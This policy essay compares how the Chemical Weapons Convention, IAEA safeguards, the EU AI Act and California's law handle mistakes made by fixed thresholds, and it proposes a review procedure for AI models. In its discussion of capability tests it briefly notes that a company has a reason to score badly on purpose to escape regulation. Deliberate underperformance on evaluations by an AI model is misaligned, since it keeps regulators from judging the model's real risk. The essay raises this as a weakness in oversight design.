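The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans toxic chemicals according to their intended purpose. Any chemical that can kill or harm people or animals through its action on life processes is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, has no list and no minimum amount,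 so it covers even chemicals invented after the treaty was negotiated.

Inspectors can't visit every chemical plant to ask about intentions, so routine checks depend on three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and on how much a plant handles in a year.

| Chemicals | Declaration required above | Routine inspections above |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent (Schedule 2) | 1 kg | 10 kg |
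| Most precursors on Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most organic chemicals on no schedule | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Schedule 1 covers agents with few peaceful uses, such as sarin. A country may have no more than one tonne of these agents in total, but a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine doesn't have to declare what it makes.

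In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in the 1970s and 1980s. The Skripals survived, but a woman named Dawn Sturgess died that July after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Less than six months before the attack, international inspectors had confirmed that Russia had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons, about 40,000 tonnes.

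No Novichok was on any schedule at the time. A Russian chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, had published their structures in 2008, but the scientific advisers to the convention's inspectorate said a few years later that they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed. In November 2019 the member states made the first change ever to the schedules by adding Novichoks to Schedule 1, and it took effect in June 2020. Two months later somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a similar nerve agent that was still not on any schedule.

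The general purpose criterion covered both poisons from the start, so nobody could argue that the attacks were legal because the schedules omitted the agents. But it did not help inspectors find the agents beforehand. An earlier listing might not have helped much either, because a perfume bottle holds less than 100 grams and people who hide a weapon don't declare it. Listing mainly helps with honest laboratories and with chemical companies that need to know what they may sell.

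Chlorine shows why a list of chemicals could never replace the ban on chemical weapons. International investigators found that Syrian forces had dropped it on civilians, but it is not on any schedule because industry makes tens of millions of tonnes a year for uses such as plastics and water treatment. A threshold low enough to cover a few cylinders would also cover every large swimming pool.

The convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote to do so within 12 hours. No government used this power to look beyond the list in the convention's first 25 years, partly because an accuser who finds nothing is embarrassed and may face a challenge in return.

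### Iraq's undeclared programme

Nuclear inspectors had a similar shock in 1991. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider access to Iraq than an ordinary safeguards agreement does. Inspectors found a large programme to enrich uranium with electromagnets, helped by a defector's account and American satellite images. Some of the development work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the complex where the IAEA had been regularly checking research reactors.

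The inspectors' accounts of the declared material were accurate. In 1990 Iraq had also started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel, but the war interrupted it and inspectors later accounted for the fuel. So the IAEA could meet its inspection goals for declared material while Iraq had a secret weapons programme nearby. The goals concerned whether Iraq's declaration was *correct*, but the Agency also needed to know whether it was *complete*, and it could not learn that from the amount of plutonium or uranium-235 in a store.

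The model safeguards agreement had always covered all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not. In 1992 the IAEA's Board confirmed that inspectors could demand "special inspections" at undeclared places. The agency soon demanded one in North Korea, where samples suggested that the government had extracted plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused, and the Board reported it to the Security Council.

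The Board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997 to make wider checks more routine. A state that adopts it must tell the IAEA about uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, relevant research and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can wipe surfaces with cloths to look for microscopic particles of enriched uranium, which can reveal work that left too little material to weigh. More than 140 states have a protocol in force, but joining is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021.

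The protocol led South Korea to tell the IAEA in 2004 that its scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers, some of it to 77%. This was far too little for a bomb, and inspectors could never have found it through material accounting. South Korea still breached its obligations by not declaring the experiment.

### Plans for individual states

Under the state-level approach, the IAEA considers a country as a whole instead of applying the same checklist to each type of plant. Analysts first list the ways the state could get material for a weapon. A country with power reactors but no reprocessing plant could, for example, divert used fuel, extract the plutonium at a hidden plant and turn it into metal. The analysts estimate how long each step would take, decide which steps they most need to detect, and choose inspections for those steps. Two countries with the same weight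 of plutonium can therefore have different inspection plans.

Russia and several other governments objected when the IAEA described its plans to extend this approach in 2012 and 2013. They feared that officials would go easy on friends of the West and rely on intelligence from hostile governments. The IAEA replied that the approach gave it no new legal rights and that it would apply the same process to every state. In 2014 it listed six factors that it would use to distinguish between states:

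- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusions the Agency has drawn under it;
- the state's nuclear industry and technical abilities;
- the quality of its national accounting system;
- the Agency's ability to use particular inspection methods there;
- how well the state cooperates;
- the Agency's past experience in the state.

The first two are mostly matters of fact, while cooperation leaves more room for opinion. The list still improves on unexplained discretion, because it excludes factors such as a state's alliances or form of government. But the plans for individual states are confidential, so a government that suspects unfair treatment can't compare its plan with its neighbour's.

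South Korea and Iran show how the suspicion arises. The Board expressed serious concern about the Korean experiments in 2004 but did not formally find South Korea non-compliant. It found Iran non-compliant in 2005 and reported the country to the Security Council the next year. The cases were very different, since Iran had hidden a much larger programme for 18 years, while South Korea had reported its own small one. But there was no written standard for how serious a breach had to be before the Board would go beyond a warning.

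Applying the same thresholds everywhere can also concentrate inspections where there is little suspicion. Two Japanese reprocessing plants took up a fifth of the IAEA's inspection effort in 2008, although few people suspected Japan of building a bomb. If inspectors consider only the amount of declared material, they will spend most of their time in countries with large civilian industries and little in a country with a hidden plant and almost no declared material.

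Sokolski (2008), in *Falling Behind*, warned against moving too far from material accountancy. He wanted the IAEA to make it the top safeguards task again, and to close the gap between the material it had to track and its ability to track it before taking on work such as searching for weapons-related activities. He also objected that the Agency published only aggregate figures for missing material. Yet he noted that information about a shipment of uranium from China first alerted the IAEA to suspicious work in Iran, which is a good argument for looking beyond accounts of declared material. He summarised the sceptics' view that national intelligence agencies almost always find the violators. If the sceptics are right, the Agency needs a way to use intelligence tips without simply believing them.

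### Designation and rebuttal in Europe

The European Commission can designate models below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and providers can contest the presumption that applies above it, so the threshold can be corrected in both directions. But a mistake about a model's status can determine whether anybody has to assess its risks at all. Under the chemical convention, by contrast, the ban applies whatever the schedules contain, so a mistake in them changes only who has to declare and where inspectors go.

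To designate a model, officials use the criteria in an annex to the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*. These include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the amount of compute and the kinds of input and output. The annex also lists test results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. It also includes a numerical threshold, because the lawmakers presume a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The European Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents, though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

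The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom it appointed on June 1, 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert needs a simple majority, while a third of the members can ask the Commission to demand information from a company. If everyone votes, an alert needs 31 experts and a request needs 20. The lower requirement for a request is sensible, since experts may need the information to decide whether to issue an alert. But the Commission can refuse the request, and it doesn't have to designate a model after an alert.

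A rebuttal can be hard to win. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks. A poor score on capability tests would help, but the provider must ultimately prove that a risk is absent. If the Commission has designated a company's model, the company can ask for reassessment only after six months, and only with new reasons.

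As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public case of the Commission designating a model below the threshold or accepting a provider's rebuttal. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only in August, so the lack of cases shows little. A rebuttal could also succeed without outsiders noticing, because the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not a list of models it has excused.

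The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has begun to collect evidence. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. It also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models. Reports through these channels could provide grounds for designating a model whose compute looks unremarkable. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more information about their recent safety incidents.

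Staffing may limit these powers more than the legal text does. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, with supporters in the European Parliament and academia, warn that the heaviest duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

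The Commission has also put off refining the criteria for designation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note prioritised reviewing the compute threshold that year and "de-prioritised" the systemic-risk criteria. This is understandable with so few staff, since one change to the threshold can settle the status of many models. But it leaves companies below the threshold with little guidance on what might lead to a designation. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that Yoshua Bengio and other outside experts supported combining a revised threshold with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already had such a mechanism, so they presumably wanted a more practical one.

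California has no equivalent to either power, because its compute threshold alone determines a model's status. Judgment enters later, when large developers write their own safety frameworks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandated transparency of this kind on the grounds that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Letting developers write their own frameworks adds flexibility only for companies the law already covers.

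### Regulating the company or testing the model

A law can also rely less on one threshold by covering whole companies. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote in November 2026, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's system for years. It describes an approach, first outlined in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in which companies design their own risk management and government bodies verify their claims. A company-wide rule suits this approach well because risk management involves staff, security and internal decisions, which can't be judged from a single model's compute.

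*Frontier AI Auditing* makes a stronger case for examining the company. Harm can come from a model that nobody has released, and a test of one model may overlook weak security around it. A company-wide duty would have applied to the two OpenAI test models of July 2026 regardless of how much compute they had used, although California would also have needed a broader definition of an incident. But somebody still has to choose which companies such a duty covers, and a very large company might face duties for a dozen harmless products.

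The same paper defines frontier AI by performance. It covers general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the state of the art. This would catch a model that used efficient methods to reach a high level with little compute. Suppose the largest training run uses 10^27 operations, the largest runs grow 4.6-fold a year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year. A model that matched the leader of a year ago would then need about

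10^27 / (4.6 × 3) ≈ 7.2 × 10^25

operations. It would be above Europe's threshold and below California's. If efficiency improved 60-fold a year, the model would need only about 3.6 × 10^24 and fall below both.

The definition doesn't use compute, but it requires an agreed measure of performance, and a model might be three months behind in programming and two years behind in biology. It is also relative, so a dangerous model would leave the category once it was more than a year behind.

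Capability tests could supply the measure. In one of the studies that Erben and colleagues collected for the Commission, researchers propose combining scores from a varied set of tests, for example MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond, which ask difficult academic questions, MATH-level-5 and the programming test HumanEval. The combined score is

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ + *w*₄*s*₄,

where each *s* is a test score and each *w* its weight. The researchers set the weights with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination on which the models differ most. A model has high-impact capabilities if *S* exceeds a threshold based on a reference model that the authority chooses. A group of experts would oversee the tests, and the authority would update the method every six months.

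Old tests would still work if the reference score were fixed, since a far stronger model would also score above it, but they would fail if the reference had to rise as the leading models improved. If those models average 95% on all four tests, a successor can beat them by at most five points. Developers normally advertise their scores, but a company that wants to avoid the rules also has a reason to do badly on the tests.

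*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study in the collection, proposes a "dual trigger" that combines capability tests with tests of specific dangers, such as help with cyberattacks. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, also in the collection, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, because some harms, such as those from a biased model, become serious only at scale.

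How a law combines such tests matters as much as which tests it uses. Suppose a compute test flags 70% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, a capability test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 70% | 20% |
| Capability alone | 80% | 10% |
| Both required | 56% | 2% |
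| Either sufficient | 94% | 28% |

Most of California's duties apply only to companies that meet both its compute and revenue tests, as the Carnegie Endowment points out. This spares many companies, but one that should be covered escapes if either test misses it. In Europe, either meeting the threshold or being designated is enough, at least in law. In practice the errors won't be independent, because a new kind of danger may escape every test, and then even the last row is too optimistic.

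### When the number and the concern disagree

Decisions are harder when the count is clear but the result looks wrong. One model may have used 4 × 10^24 operations and still break into a bank's computers in a test, while another may have used 2 × 10^25 and perform no better than much older models. These errors need different treatment because delay in correcting the first leaves people at risk, while delay in correcting the second mainly costs the developer money. The following procedure borrows from the regimes above, but its time limits are only suggestions.

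| | Below the threshold, apparently dangerous | Above the threshold, apparently harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a review | The regulator or a third of an expert panel | The developer |
| Evidence needed to start | Reason to suspect, from a test, an incident or a credible insider | Full test results and access to the model |
| Duties during the review | Keep records, report incidents, admit testers | All the usual duties |
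| Final decision | The regulator, if the model is more likely than not to be as dangerous as those the law targets | The regulator, if the developer shows that it is not |
| No decision within 60 days | Temporary duties end | Usual duties continue |
| Appeal | To an independent tribunal | To an independent tribunal |

The people who start a review should not also decide it, and neither group should collect the fines. A separate panel and a tribunal would address some of the concerns that led to California's Attorney General losing the power to widen the law, without leaving every correction to the legislature.

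Weak evidence should be enough to begin an investigation of a suspected miss, since the strongest evidence is usually inside the company. A draft European regulation would help investigators get that evidence. According to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*, it covers access to source code, model weights and infrastructure, and sets rules for the independence of outside experts. The final decision to designate a model needs stronger evidence. Carlson thinks the IAEA's Board needs a standard of "more likely than not" for diversion, and the same standard would keep an official from designating a model because of one alarming headline.

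The developer should see the evidence and have a chance to correct factual errors before the decision, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends for audits. If part of the evidence comes from an intelligence agency or a whistleblower, the regulator can withhold the source but should disclose the claim so that the developer can respond to it. The testers may be able to confirm the claim without the source.

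Existing appeals can be limited or slow. A state that disagrees with the IAEA about its safeguards agreement can usually go to arbitration, but not over a Board finding that the Agency cannot rule out diversion, when the state has most at stake. A company can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's courts, but a judgment often takes more than a year, and the model may be obsolete by then. A specialised tribunal could decide within another 30 days, and temporary duties could stay in force until it did.

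An automatic checker can compare a compute total with 10^25, but it should neither impose duties because a model looks dangerous nor remove them because it looks safe. It should pass a case to a person when:

- a model below the threshold scores higher than a model above it;
- anyone reports a serious incident, whatever the model's compute;
- the result depends on someone's purpose or intention;
- two records disagree by more than the permitted error.

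The official should receive the total, the threshold, the conflicting evidence and the records behind them with each case. A bare risk score would be easier to read but hard to question, and busy officials would probably follow it by default.

The checker can easily create more work than reviewers can handle. Suppose four of the 200 models below the threshold are dangerous, and the checker flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the rest. It would flag about 23 models, including three or four dangerous ones. If a review takes three people two months, a unit of 36 people that can spend a quarter of its time on reviews can finish only 18 a year. Officials would have to rank the cases by possible harm, hire more people or accept that some flagged models would wait. Any random checks should include some unflagged models, to show what the checker misses.

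The regulator should publish its reasons for each ruling, leaving out trade secrets. Findings also need an expiry date, because a developer may retrain the model or give it new tools. If officials keep overriding the threshold in the same direction for the same reason, it probably needs to change.
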